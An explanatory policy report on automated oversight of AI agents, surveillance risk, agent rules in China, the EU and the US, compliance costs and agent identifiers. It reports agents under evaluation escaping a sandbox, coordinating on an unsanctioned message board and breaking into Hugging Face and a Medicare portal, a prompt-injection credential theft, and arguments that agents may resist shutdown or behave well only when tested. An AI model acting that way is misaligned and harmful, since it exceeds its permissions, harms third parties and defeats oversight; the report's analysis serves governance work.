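# Automated regulatory oversight of AI agents and the risk of a surveillance state

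## What it means to oversee AI agents in use

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, with little human direction. A program that only drafts an email when asked is barely an agent, while one that also sends the email, reads the reply and books the meeting is an agent. Agents are too numerous and act too fast for officials to check by hand whether they keep to the law. Under proposals for automated regulatory oversight, software would identify agents, record what they do, search the records for breaches and, in some designs, stop an action before it takes effect. The objection is that a record of what an agent did is often also a record of what its user did. A government with enough of these records could become a surveillance state, meaning one that routinely collects identifiable records of most people's activity and can use them without effective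 limits.

### An agent with a bank account and a tax return

In a hypothetical case, a self-employed translator subscribes to an app whose agent manages her bank account and prepares her tax return. She is the user, the person whose instructions the agent acts on. The firm that runs the agent and offers it to her is the deployer. The developer is whoever built the model or the software around it that lets it plan, remember and use tools. This may be the deployer or several other firms. Her bank and the tax authority's filing website are service providers, the outside systems the agent interacts with. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out this division of roles, which is useful mainly because each party sees a different part of what happens.

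| What the agent does | What the deployer can see | What the bank sees | What the tax authority sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the instruction to avoid an overdraft and file the return on time | The whole instruction | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fetches a year of transactions | The request and every transaction that comes back | A request for data it already holds | Nothing |
| Sorts payments into business and private | The agent's working, including a guess about a payment to a clinic | Nothing | Nothing |
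| Moves money into a tax reserve | The transfer and the reason for it | The transfer | Nothing |
| Files the return | The return and the receipt | Nothing | The figures on the return |

The deployer has by far the fullest view. It generally has access to all the agent's outputs, as Chan and colleagues explain, and in principle to all its inputs, though it may choose not to collect or store the inputs to protect privacy. A service provider sees only the activity that involves its own service. The translator sees her instruction and whatever the app reports back, which can be much less than the deployer holds. The text passes through the developer's computers if the app sends each step to a model running there, but the developer may see nothing if the deployer runs the model itself.

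Officials appear only in the table's last column, where they receive a return that looks like any other. Unless the agent carries some kind of identifier, the tax authority cannot tell whether a person or an agent filed it. The authority lacks what Chan and colleagues call visibility, which is information about where, why and how people use agents, and who uses them. They distinguish visibility from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. A regulator could have complete visibility of the translator's agent and still not know why the model treated a dentist's bill as a business expense.

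Chan and colleagues draw on existing kinds of supervision to make their case for visibility. Employers review their staff, shareholders have the accounts audited, and financial regulators watch trading algorithms. The translator's agent complicates this because banking and tax officials supervise different parts of its work, and no single office would see all of it. Chan and colleagues asked for more study of the possible measures and the harm these might do, including to privacy, and did not recommend introducing monitoring immediately.

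### Why testing before release falls short

Testing an agent before release and inspecting its deployer once a year would not replace oversight in use. Testing catches faults in the model itself, but deployers and users keep changing an agent after its release by training the model further, connecting it to new tools and restructuring the software that calls on it. Chan and colleagues add that two agents built on the same model can have different tools and behave differently because of their instructions. If the translator's agent could only read bank statements when it was tested, and the deployer connects it to payments in March, the test result is out of date even though the model has not changed.

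Tool use has moved in this direction. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, sorted agents' tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and "action" tools, which directly change something outside the agent, such as a file, an inbox or the course of a drone. Action tools' share of total usage rose from 27% to 65% over 16 months. The rise probably reflects programmers' agents more than agents with access to a bank account, because software development accounts for 67% of all the tools and most action tools do medium-stakes jobs such as editing files. But tools for financial transactions also exist, and the institute uses them to demonstrate how a regulator could follow changes in tool use without reading what the models write.

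Speed is a separate difficulty. Having a person approve each step is a safeguard only if she has time to read it, and agents are appealing largely because she doesn't have to. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession before a human notices. A yearly inspection would find the results months later. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer on the human supervision of agents, treats failure as an ordinary part of how these systems work. An agent can fail when it turns a goal into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions. It may mistake the user's intent, lose context or misuse a tool. An apparent success may also be partial, as when the translator's return is filed on time but omits one source of income. According to the primer, users can oversee agents only where builders have deliberately designed the means to do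 so. Requiring human approval, with nothing more, therefore seems a rather weak safeguard.

Some harms are visible only across many cases. Chan and colleagues imagine a hiring agent that screens résumés, interviews candidates, decides whom to hire and then assesses how the recruits perform. A bias in its choices might be apparent only to someone who compared many companies using such agents. Agents that share an underlying model may also share its faults. If the translator's agent misreads a rule on home-office costs, the same mistake could appear in a hundred thousand other tax returns, each looking like an honest slip. The tax authority has all the returns and might spot the pattern, but it would struggle to find the cause without knowing which returns came from the same agent.

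Agents can also trigger one another, as automated trading programs did in the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", and they can start other agents to do part of a task. Anyone switching an agent off would need to know whether it had started others, but in 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining this.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to a technical report OpenAI published that August, it had been running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment separate from the public internet, with certain safeguards off so that the results would reflect what the models could do. Since May, agents had been leaving notes for one another in a service that supplied them with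 software packages. From 8 July they exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet, where they found exposed login credentials of Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems while looking for material that would help with their test tasks.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. The Washington Examiner reported that about 700 attacked Hugging Face directly (*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

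The warnings had begun earlier, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to systematic probing of its research network. Staff traced the activity to an evaluation and to the improvised message board, and the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out the package service. OpenAI took it offline, closed the holes it had found and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July, one day before agents got out by another route. It next detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That may well be right, but the company is assessing its own safeguards.

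An intrusion at Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, did less damage but took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the public models was researching medical spending. It hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the intrusion, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the intrusion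 nine days after the email.

The harm appears small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". He also described the agent's contacts with three other public bodies as "entirely normal", but the later timeline includes a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of them. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic have since acknowledged to the Australian parliament that reporting such a breach was voluntary. They said they would welcome a legal duty to report, and the government has promised one,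 according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Both intrusions happened during OpenAI's own testing and training, with agents that lacked the safeguards of its products, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent like the translator's would break into a system. They are more useful for showing how long an intrusion can go unnoticed, both by a company that holds its own agents' records and by the agency whose system an agent has entered.

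### Stages and objects of oversight

Oversight has several stages and can fail at any of them. There has to be a rule, for example that no agent may file a tax return until the taxpayer has approved it. An identity has to link each action to a particular agent and to somebody who answers for it. Somebody has to keep a record of what the agent did. A person or a program then has to detect a breach, either in the record or while the action is under way. Officials need access to the record itself, a summary or a notice from the company. Finally, someone has to intervene by blocking a payment, suspending the agent or fining the firm. At OpenAI on 27 June, detection worked, but the staff decided not to intervene. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August, but officials had no access to that information for another four weeks.

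It also matters whether officials are overseeing the developer, the agent or the user. Oversight of a developer concerns the model and the company's conduct: which tests it ran, how it secured its systems, when it reported a breach. Little of this requires a customer's name. The incidents of 2026 were a matter for developer oversight because the agents were working on the company's own tasks, so a duty to report the incidents need not have exposed any customer's affairs. Oversight of an agent concerns particular actions, such as a transfer or a filed return. Oversight of a user concerns the person who gave the instruction and what she wanted. This is sometimes justified. If somebody uses an agent to empty other people's accounts, enforcers will need a way to identify that person and hold him responsible, as Chan and colleagues argue of malicious use in general.

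These distinctions are hard to maintain with the translator's agent. The agent's actions are her transfers, and its record includes the clinic and the guess about it. An official who wanted only to check that the agent had followed the rules would be reading through her finances for the year, so watching the agent may amount to watching the user. Her bank and the tax authority already hold much of this information, but the agent's record combines the two sets and adds her reasons, which neither had.

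Whether a scheme is oversight or mass surveillance depends on its details. The five questions below are a working list for telling the two apart, written for this report rather than taken from any statute or paper.

1. Whom does the scheme cover? It might apply only to agents that move large sums, or to every agent, which in time could mean nearly everyone.
2. Can officials identify the people behind the agents? A count of faulty returns by app tells the tax authority something useful without a single name in it.
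3. For what purpose may officials use the records? If the police can search a file that exists for tax compliance, the translator's visit to the clinic has become available for a purpose she never had in view.
4. Who authorises access? An agency that approves its own requests has little reason to refuse them. A court is a stronger check, though a weak one if a single order can cover every user of an app.
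5. What redress exists? If a monitor mistakes the transfer to her tax reserve for fraud and the bank freezes the account, the translator needs to find out why, and she needs someone with the power to reverse it before the tax falls due.

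## Rules on the use of agents and the cost of complying with them

Nobody can detect a breach without a rule to compare an agent's conduct with, and governments have so far written few rules that mention agents. The wording of a rule also affects how much of a user's life enforcers must examine. A bank can enforce a €500 limit on transfers by reading one number, while enforcing a ban on agents that make lonely people dependent on them would require somebody to read users' conversations with them.

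### Kinds of rule, from disclosure to bans

The table lists the main kinds of rule, roughly from lenient to strict, with an example of each for the translator's agent. The order is only rough because a licence that every applicant receives may restrict an agent less than a low spending limit.

| Kind of rule | Example for the translator's agent | Harm it addresses | What software can check |
|---|---|---|---|
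| Disclosure | The agent marks each return it files as prepared by AI | Officials and businesses do not know they are dealing with an agent | Whether the mark is there, but not whether an unmarked return came from a person |
| Limits on permissions | The agent may read every account but pay out at most €500 a day | Costly mistakes, and thieves who trick the agent | Each payment against the limit, but not whether a permitted payment was sensible |
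| Human approval | The agent files nothing until the translator has approved it | Mistakes that are hard to undo | Whether she approved before the filing, but not whether she read the return |
| Filing or licensing | The deployer registers the agent, or obtains permission, before release | Unsafe agents on sale, and officials who do not know of them | Whether a version is on the register, but not whether the firm described it truthfully |
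| Recall | The deployer withdraws a version that misreads the rule on home-office costs | Faults that come to light after release and affect many users | Whether the deployer still runs that version, though this does not correct the returns already filed |
| Ban | No agent may take out a loan in a customer's name | Harm too serious to leave to careful conduct | Whether the agent applied to a known lender, but not every way round the ban |

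A spending cap is among the easiest rules to check. When the agent requests a transfer, the bank's software adds the amount to what the agent has already paid that day and refuses the transfer if the total exceeds €500. The check does not depend on what the payment is for. Somebody still has to decide what counts, such as whether a yearly subscription is one payment or twelve, and whether a second agent started by the first gets its own allowance.

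A duty of reasonable care sets no such number. Suppose the agent treats a clinic's bill as a business expense and the tax authority fines the translator. A court would ask what a careful deployer would have done, given how often the agent made this kind of mistake, whether the firm knew, and what another check would have cost. Software can supply evidence, such as an error rate or proof that the firm ran its tests, but it cannot settle the question. A program designed to do so would have to read far more of the translator's records than the bank reads to apply the cap.

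The cap is cruder than a general duty. It blocks a legitimate €3,000 tax payment on the day it is due but allows payments of €400 a day to a fraudster. Legislators therefore have reason to keep both, using fixed limits for the losses they can foresee and a general duty for the rest.

Limits on permissions also hold when the agent itself goes wrong. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes an attack in which someone planted hidden instructions in a webpage. An agent browsing the page for a user followed them and sent the user's login credentials to an outside server. A cap enforced by the bank would still limit that agent, though not a thief who logs in with the stolen password. A legal analysis in Chinese, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, describes a more everyday case, in which a customer-service agent meant only to look up orders issues refunds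 because nobody narrowed its permissions.

### China's guidelines of May 2026

China has a national policy specifically on agents. On 8 May 2026 its internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry issued guidelines that promote agents as much as they restrain them. The guidelines list 19 uses, in fields from scientific research to social governance, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The internet regulator explained the restraints the same day in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026), citing privacy leaks, actions beyond what the user had authorised and loss of control.

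The guidelines sort agents into tiers by where people use them and how much damage they could do. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides an unofficial English translation. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the sector's regulator decide which uses are permissible. They may also require firms to file an agent with the authorities, have it tested and recall it if it proves faulty. For entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely on firms to assess themselves and report information, and on platforms and industry bodies to do much of the policing.

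Another provision separates decisions that only the user may take, decisions the agent may take with the user's authorisation, and decisions it may take alone. The user keeps the final say over all of them. The guidelines do not specify which decisions belong in each class, so it is unclear whether an agent like the translator's could file a return by itself. Geopolitechs observes in its commentary that regulators could end up deciding matters that used to be left to product designers, such as whether an agent may pay for things or delete files.

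Some press coverage made the guidelines sound firmer than they are. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reported that sectors such as healthcare and public safety would face mandatory standards, government filing and recalls. In the translation, officials should support the writing of mandatory standards in fields including healthcare and public security, and regulators choose which sectors are subject to filing and recall. City News Service also attributed a goal of 70% adoption by 2027 to the guidelines, but the Cyberspace Administration of China traces that goal to a State Council document of August 2025. Mondaq's analysis describes the guidelines as a policy document. A firm's duties will depend on existing laws and on what the regulators issue next.

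Five months later the tiers were still at an early stage, at least in the capital. In its new measures on agents, the city of Beijing promises to "explore" tiered supervision, according to the state newspaper 科技日报's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026). But filing had already begun, and the newspaper lists phone assistants from Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao, ByteDance's AI brand, as filed with the authorities.

In November the industry ministry published a much more specific notice on phones, tablets and wearables that come with an agent installed. As summarised in IT之家's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配*, the notice adds a check of the agent to the tests a device must pass before it may connect to the telephone network. A maker that wants to upgrade the agent on devices already in use must send the ministry a plan covering the timing, the number and kind of users, and the security and anti-fraud measures. Afterwards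 it must send a report, and it may not formally offer the upgraded service until the ministry has had experts assess it. App stores must set a deadline for agents that have not passed the compatibility check, or remove them. An agent may not force access to another app unless that app's developer has consented by electronic signature, a limit on permissions that software can check precisely.

The review of upgrades addresses the weakness of one-off testing, but it might delay an urgent security fix if the experts work slowly. The notice seems to require fairly little information about individual users. 天极网's *工信部为智能体终端立规* reports that a research institute and testing laboratories will build a filing database of agent versions and device models, which is information about products rather than people. The notice also calls for a unique identity code on each agent, which could reveal more about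 users.

### The EU AI Act and its delayed duties

The EU's AI Act was proposed in April 2021, before capable agents existed, and has been in force since August 2024. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents still count as "AI systems" under the Act. But most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. An agent is high-risk if it is, or serves as a safety component of, certain regulated products, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A hiring agent would fall within a listed area, but the translator's app probably would not, even though it can empty her bank account.

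Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is anyone who uses a system in the course of their work. The translator might therefore be a deployer, since she uses the app for her business. Separate duties already apply to providers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice gives the details. But Gardhouse and Oueslati want the EU's AI Office, which oversees such models, to clarify how far a provider must foresee what agents other firms will build on its model.

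*Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse and colleagues, finds gaps in the Act in five areas: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which is straightforward to test when there is a right answer. But an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so an examiner cannot simply mark its choices right or wrong. The paper opens with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Each sale could have passed as a valid transaction, and the failure was clearest in the month's accounts.

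The Act tells providers of high-risk systems to guard against attacks that include corrupted training data and inputs designed to fool a model. According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, this list reflects older threats and misses those specific to agents, such as instructions hidden in a webpage (prompt injection). On privacy, the drafters had in mind a finite dataset that a firm could clean up before its system went live. The translator's agent, however, collects data as it works, and it comes across her clinic bill during a tax job. The Act also requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights for some high-risk uses, but it exempts many others, including private employers' systems. It treats the assessment as a periodic exercise, although the way an agent makes decisions may change between assessments.

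The mismatch is clearest in Article 14's "stop button" requirement, under which a person must be able to halt a high-risk system. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that an agent dealing with outside systems may have no safe state to return to. If the translator stops her agent after it has filed the return but before it has paid the tax, she owes money and no payment is under way. Stopping it earlier might have left her worse off, with no return filed. They argue that real control depends on technical tools such as automatic logging and the detection of unusual behaviour, whereas the Act treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention.

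National market surveillance authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents blur the boundary between their responsibilities, which could delay action, and doubt that governments have the technical staff. This analysis is based on the text and the institutions, since no authority has yet had occasion to enforce the high-risk duties against an agent. Regulators may interpret "accuracy" or "stop" more flexibly than the paper expects.

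The Act's high-risk duties have been delayed until 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU governments gave final approval to the delay on 29 June 2026. The technical standards that will explain how to meet the duties are also late, and in May Gardhouse and Oueslati expected them towards the end of 2026. They want the standards to cover agents explicitly, starting with human oversight, data that an agent gathers while it works and open-ended tasks with no right answer. The delay gives the standards committee time to do this. It also lets companies use hiring agents in the EU for another year or more without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, though other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, still apply.

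### American drafts and state laws

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a draft of an AI AGENT Act for comment on 29 June 2026. The draft has no legal force. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, describes it as the first draft federal law to deal with the power of agents. It mainly covers online shopping and other online consumer services. Platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to let people use an agent of their choice. For instance, a customer could send an independent agent to buy things on Amazon. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Alexa would have to act in her interests, not Amazon's.

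Firms would have to register such agents with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, before they could represent anyone. Each agent would have to protect the user's data and keep real-time records of its actions that the user could see. It could not pass its authority to another agent without the user's express permission, which the user could withdraw. It also could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or act against the user's reasonable expectations. Software can check whether an agent keeps records and probably whether it passes on its authority. The duties of loyalty are closer to reasonable care in that they require judgment. If an agent picks a seller that pays the agent's maker a commission, for example, someone has to decide whether the user would have done better elsewhere.

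Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, thinks that keeping an agent faithful and verifying that it has stayed so is a very hard technical problem. She adds that the EU has struggled to enforce comparable duties on Meta and Apple to open up their services. She says Warner published a discussion draft and not a bill because the conditions for such a law are not yet in place. These include agents that can read a consumer's interests and consumers who can follow what agents do.

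The states have moved faster, but mostly with laws aimed at developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also aimed at developers of the most advanced models. Neither law regulates what the firm behind the translator's app may let its agent do with her money. A 2025 Illinois law comes closer to regulating use, because it forbids companies to offer AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional, whatever model they use.

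### The case for stricter rules

In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and three co-authors argued that governments should go much further. They were concerned with long-term planning agents, which choose a plan according to how well it serves a goal over a long period. If such an agent is rewarded for reaching its goal, it has a reason to prevent people from withdrawing the reward or switching it off. It can have this reason without malice, because being switched off would make it less likely to reach the goal.

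Testing would not settle whether a sufficiently capable agent behaves this way. Good behaviour proves little if the test gives the agent no real chance to escape human control, and a test that does give it that chance is dangerous. A capable agent might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until it is released. Cohen and his co-authors concluded that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should control the resources needed to build them.

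The argument depends on agents having abilities and long-range goals that most products lack, so it does not justify banning an app that sorts bank payments. The break-in at Hugging Face lends it some support, since OpenAI's agents attacked the company to get better test results. But they were working on assigned tasks, so the incident does not show that they were planning long-term to avoid human control.

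Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* makes the broader case that AI agents pose a new version of an old problem, hiring someone whose work one cannot fully watch. A broker or a lawyer knows things the client does not, has discretion and may serve someone else's interests. Clients usually respond by tying pay to results, supervising the work or threatening to punish disloyalty. Kolt doubts that these remedies carry over well to software that is not paid and works too fast for anyone to supervise closely. He favours better visibility of agents and clearer liability for the harm they do. Kolt also co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, so the agreement among these works partly reflects one scholar's views.

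### The cost objection

Critics of strict rules worry about what firms would spend on compliance, which firms could afford it and whether anyone yet knows enough to write good rules. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, collects estimates of compliance costs in other fields. California put the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion. Compliance with rules on financial crime costs an estimated $61 billion in the US and Canada. By another estimate, the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks.

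Some of the costs of regulation fall on consumers. The paper cites a finding that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of available apps out of the Google Play Store and reduced the benefit consumers got from the app market by about a third. That loss does not account for any gains in privacy. None of the figures concerns agents, and the paper does not treat high costs as a decisive argument against any particular rule.

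Fixed compliance costs burden small firms most. A $500,000 evaluation is a negligible expense for a company with a billion dollars in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up with one million. Legislators have usually responded by exempting smaller developers through thresholds based on computing power. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California uses 10²⁶, which cost roughly $100 million in 2023. According to the paper, newer models that reason at length before answering have weakened the link between training computation and ability. The thresholds are also of little use for judging firms that turn models into agents, because a company of five people can connect somebody else's model to a bank account without training anything.

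The AI Act is good evidence for the complaint that rules are made too early. Its drafters wrote it for the AI that existed in 2021, and it fits agents awkwardly. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore want the law adapted quickly, though a critic of regulation could argue that lawmakers should have waited.

### Automated compliance

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* replies to the cost objection in a way that people on both sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI might accept. Its two authors, who place themselves on opposite sides of that debate, argue that the AI systems that make regulation seem urgent will also be able to do much of the compliance work. A compliance system could test a model for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, write the reports the law requires and correspond with the regulator.

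For the firm behind the translator's app, such a system might track changes in tax law and test each new version of the agent on a few thousand sample returns. If something went wrong, it could draft the notice to the authorities within minutes. But drafting hardly delayed OpenAI's notice in the Medicare case, and faster software does not help much if nobody decides to send the notice.

Some compliance costs would remain. A software agent cannot physically guard a data centre. If the law requires people to probe a model for weaknesses, AI cannot take their place, and it cannot shorten a six-month wait that the law imposes before a developer distributes a model. The paper is cautious about compliance products already on sale because many of the claims about them come from the companies that sell them. It describes as "fairly modest" its own claim that AI will reduce the cost of compliance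 in some cases. This forecast is plausible, but nobody has measured the savings for rules on agents.

Cheaper monitoring could also lead to more of it. A firm can afford to have a compliance officer read only a sample of its records, but a program can read all of them, including every payment the translator has made. A legislature that knows this may be tempted to require firms to check every record.

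### A law that waits for its tool

When a government imposes a costly rule, technology sometimes makes compliance cheaper later. The Obama administration's Clean Power Plan turned out to cost far less than first estimated, largely because renewable energy became cheaper. But the savings may come too late for small firms to survive. The Institute for Law & AI's paper therefore proposes an "automatability trigger", a clause under which a law takes effect only when AI can largely automate compliance with it.

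The worked example is an imaginary law about models, not agents. It would fine anyone who exported the weights of certain models without authorisation. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model and allow others to run it. The law would cover a model if its training used more than $10 million of computing power and it gave real help to someone without advanced training who was trying to engineer a pathogen. "Real help" means raising the chance of success by 50%, or cutting the cost by 50%, compared with what the same person could do with only the internet. Human experts currently do much of the testing for this, which a large developer can afford but a small one may not be able to.

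The law would come into force one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable automated tool existed. The tool would have to:

- wrongly classify at most 1% of the models outside the law as covered, and miss at most 1% of the models that the law does cover;
- be available to every firm subject to the law, on fair terms and for no more than $10,000 per evaluation;
- give a summary of its analysis that a person could easily check.

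All these figures are placeholders for a legislature to fill in, but suppose that firms submit 1,000 models and the law covers ten of them. The tool would catch nearly all of the ten and would also flag about ten of the other 990, so the law would not cover roughly half of the flagged models. That is tolerable if an expert reviews the 20 flagged cases, which is presumably the purpose of the summary. Checking all 1,000 models would cost at most $10 million, or $10,000 per model, and each developer would already have spent over a thousand times that on training.

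Showing that the tool was good enough in the first place would be much harder. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an examiner would have to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and find that it catches every one. There may not be 300 such models, and experts would first have to classify each one by the expensive methods that the tool is supposed to replace. The Secretary could accept weaker evidence, because the draft gives the office "reasonable discretion", but then a tool that misses more than 1% would be more likely to qualify.

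The price cap would also need rewriting for agents. A developer may release a large model only a few times a year, but a deployer can change an agent's tools or instructions every week. At $10,000 per new version, weekly changes would cost $520,000 a year, which brings back the small firm's problem. A yearly cap, or a rule that only certain changes require a new evaluation, would suit agents better.

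The more serious worry is that the danger could arrive before the tool for detecting it. The paper concedes this, and adds that the appeal of a trigger depends on whether a legislature is more afraid of regulating too early or too late. Progress in AI produces both the danger and the tool, but nothing guarantees that the tool will come first. A model might learn to help with pathogens a year before any program could reliably recognise that ability.

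The trigger also gives firms mixed incentives. According to the paper, whoever builds the tool will have a market for it. But the large developers may be best placed to build it, and the law does not apply to them until a tool exists. A legislature could set a final date on which the law takes effect with or without a tool. That would give up the guarantee of low compliance costs but give developers a reason to get the tool built.

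Delaying a duty until compliance gets cheaper makes sense only if the duty is expensive to meet. OpenAI needed no new technology to tell Australia that one of its agents had entered a Medicare portal. Duties to report an intrusion or cap an agent's payments can take effect at once, and complying with them can become cheaper later.

### Safe harbours and the risk of gaming

Once a tool exists, the law can also reward firms for using it by giving them some legal protection, often called a safe harbour. The Institute for Law & AI's paper describes several forms. Inspectors might visit the firm less often, or a court might presume that the firm had complied unless an opponent proved otherwise. In the strongest form, proper use of the tool would be conclusive evidence of reasonable care, so an injured customer could not sue for negligence. Warner's draft contains the rebuttable presumption. According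 to Goodman, independent bodies would certify that an agent meets its duties, and the certificate would count in the provider's favour until someone rebutted it.

A safe harbour turns the vague duty of reasonable care into something that software can check, which gives firms a reason to do little more than pass the check. The crudest way to cheat is to give the tool false or incomplete information. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes denying protection to firms that do so and calls for tools that resist manipulation. Other methods would be harder to punish. A firm could run the tool privately and adjust its agent until it passed, without fixing the underlying fault. The condition that every firm can buy the tool makes this easy. The paper also calls for several competing suppliers to keep prices down, but firms could then look for the most lenient tool.

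Regulators could reduce the gaming by changing the tests without notice and having experts re-examine a random sample of the agents that passed. Both measures cost money, so making a safe harbour harder to game also reduces the money it saves.

The strongest version, which treats certification as conclusive proof of care, seems a bad deal for users. If the translator's certified agent left a source of income off her return, she would lose her negligence claim before anyone looked at what had happened. Under a rebuttable presumption, she would still have a case if she could show what the agent did, when it did it and which version was running. She would need a reliable record that identifies the agent, and the deployer would probably hold it.

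## Agent identifiers and public registers

A court or tax authority needs an agent identifier to trace a faulty return to the product that prepared it. An agent identifier is a mark or credential that shows that an agent is taking part in an interaction, and sometimes which agent it is. The translator's bank could also use it to apply the €500 cap to her agent without capping her own payments.

Without identifiers, an agent can work under its user's login. Estonia lets foreigners use its online services as "e-residents", and one of them has openly described having Claude deal with the tax board and manage his bank accounts, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. He only occasionally enters the codes that confirm his identity. The tax board presumably can't distinguish Claude's actions from his own.

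### Which outputs, who can see, which agent

According to Chan and colleagues, designing an identifier means deciding which of the agent's outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it points to one particular agent.

An agent's output may be text, an image, a sound or a request to another computer system. An image can carry an identifier in a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect, though a hostile user may find it easy to remove. A request to a bank's API, the interface that programs use in place of the website, can carry the identifier in an extra line of data at the top, like those web browsers already send with every request. Chan and colleagues suggest that some types of output, such as purchases, merit an identifier, while others merit one only above a threshold, such as requests for a large amount of computing power. The translator's agent might then identify itself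 when it moves money or files the return, but not when it looks up a tax rate on a public website.

In a payment, the identifier could be visible to the bank, the recipient, the company that runs the bank's API, or any combination of them. The bank needs to see it to apply the cap. The translator's landlord does not obviously need to know that software paid the rent. But if the agent wrote to him about a broken boiler, a regulator could require it to say that it is not human, as some laws on bots already do. Other agents might also need to see the identifier, so that someone can later work out which agents triggered one another's actions.

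The third decision has the largest effect on privacy. A mark that shows only that an agent is present is enough for disclosure and for counting how many returns agents file. To find the product behind a hundred thousand identical mistakes about home-office costs, officials would need the product and version, which still would not single out the translator as long as many people use the same one. The bank would need an identifier unique to her agent to block that agent alone, and an investigator would need one to connect a particular transfer to her. The product and version seem to be enough for much of a regulator's work, and unique identifiers are easier to justify for payments and filings than for everything an agent does.

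### The agent card

An identifier can be a short number that points to a longer description, which Chan and colleagues call an agent card. The table lists the main items they suggest for the card, with invented entries for the translator's agent.

| Part of the card | What it may contain | Possible entry for the translator's agent |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying system | Test results, past incidents, the model and other components it depends on | An earlier version misread the rule on home-office costs |
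| This particular agent | Who or what started it, its goal, tools, permissions and lifetime, how easily a person can oversee it | Started by the user, may read two accounts and pay out €500 a day, has the goal of avoiding an overdraft |
| The people and firms involved | The user, the developers, the supplier of computing power, service providers, anyone the agent has dealt with | The translator, the app's maker, her bank, and a receptionist at the clinic whom the agent emailed about an invoice |

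The first row is mostly information about a product, and publishing it would harm few users. A bank could use this information to reject agents that have failed a security test. The other two rows are more sensitive. The translator's goal reveals that she is short of money, and the list of people the agent has dealt with includes a receptionist who never agreed to be listed. Chan and colleagues accept that a more detailed card is more useful but also more intrusive and takes more work to analyse, and they would ask for more detail where the activity is riskier.

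A card, like a test result, goes out of date when the deployer changes the agent's tools. Someone has to update it each time, and a bank relying on it needs some assurance that they did. The "goal" entry is harder to fill in because Chan and colleagues want it to cover both what the user asked for and what the system appears to be achieving, and the second part requires watching the agent work.

### How a signed credential works

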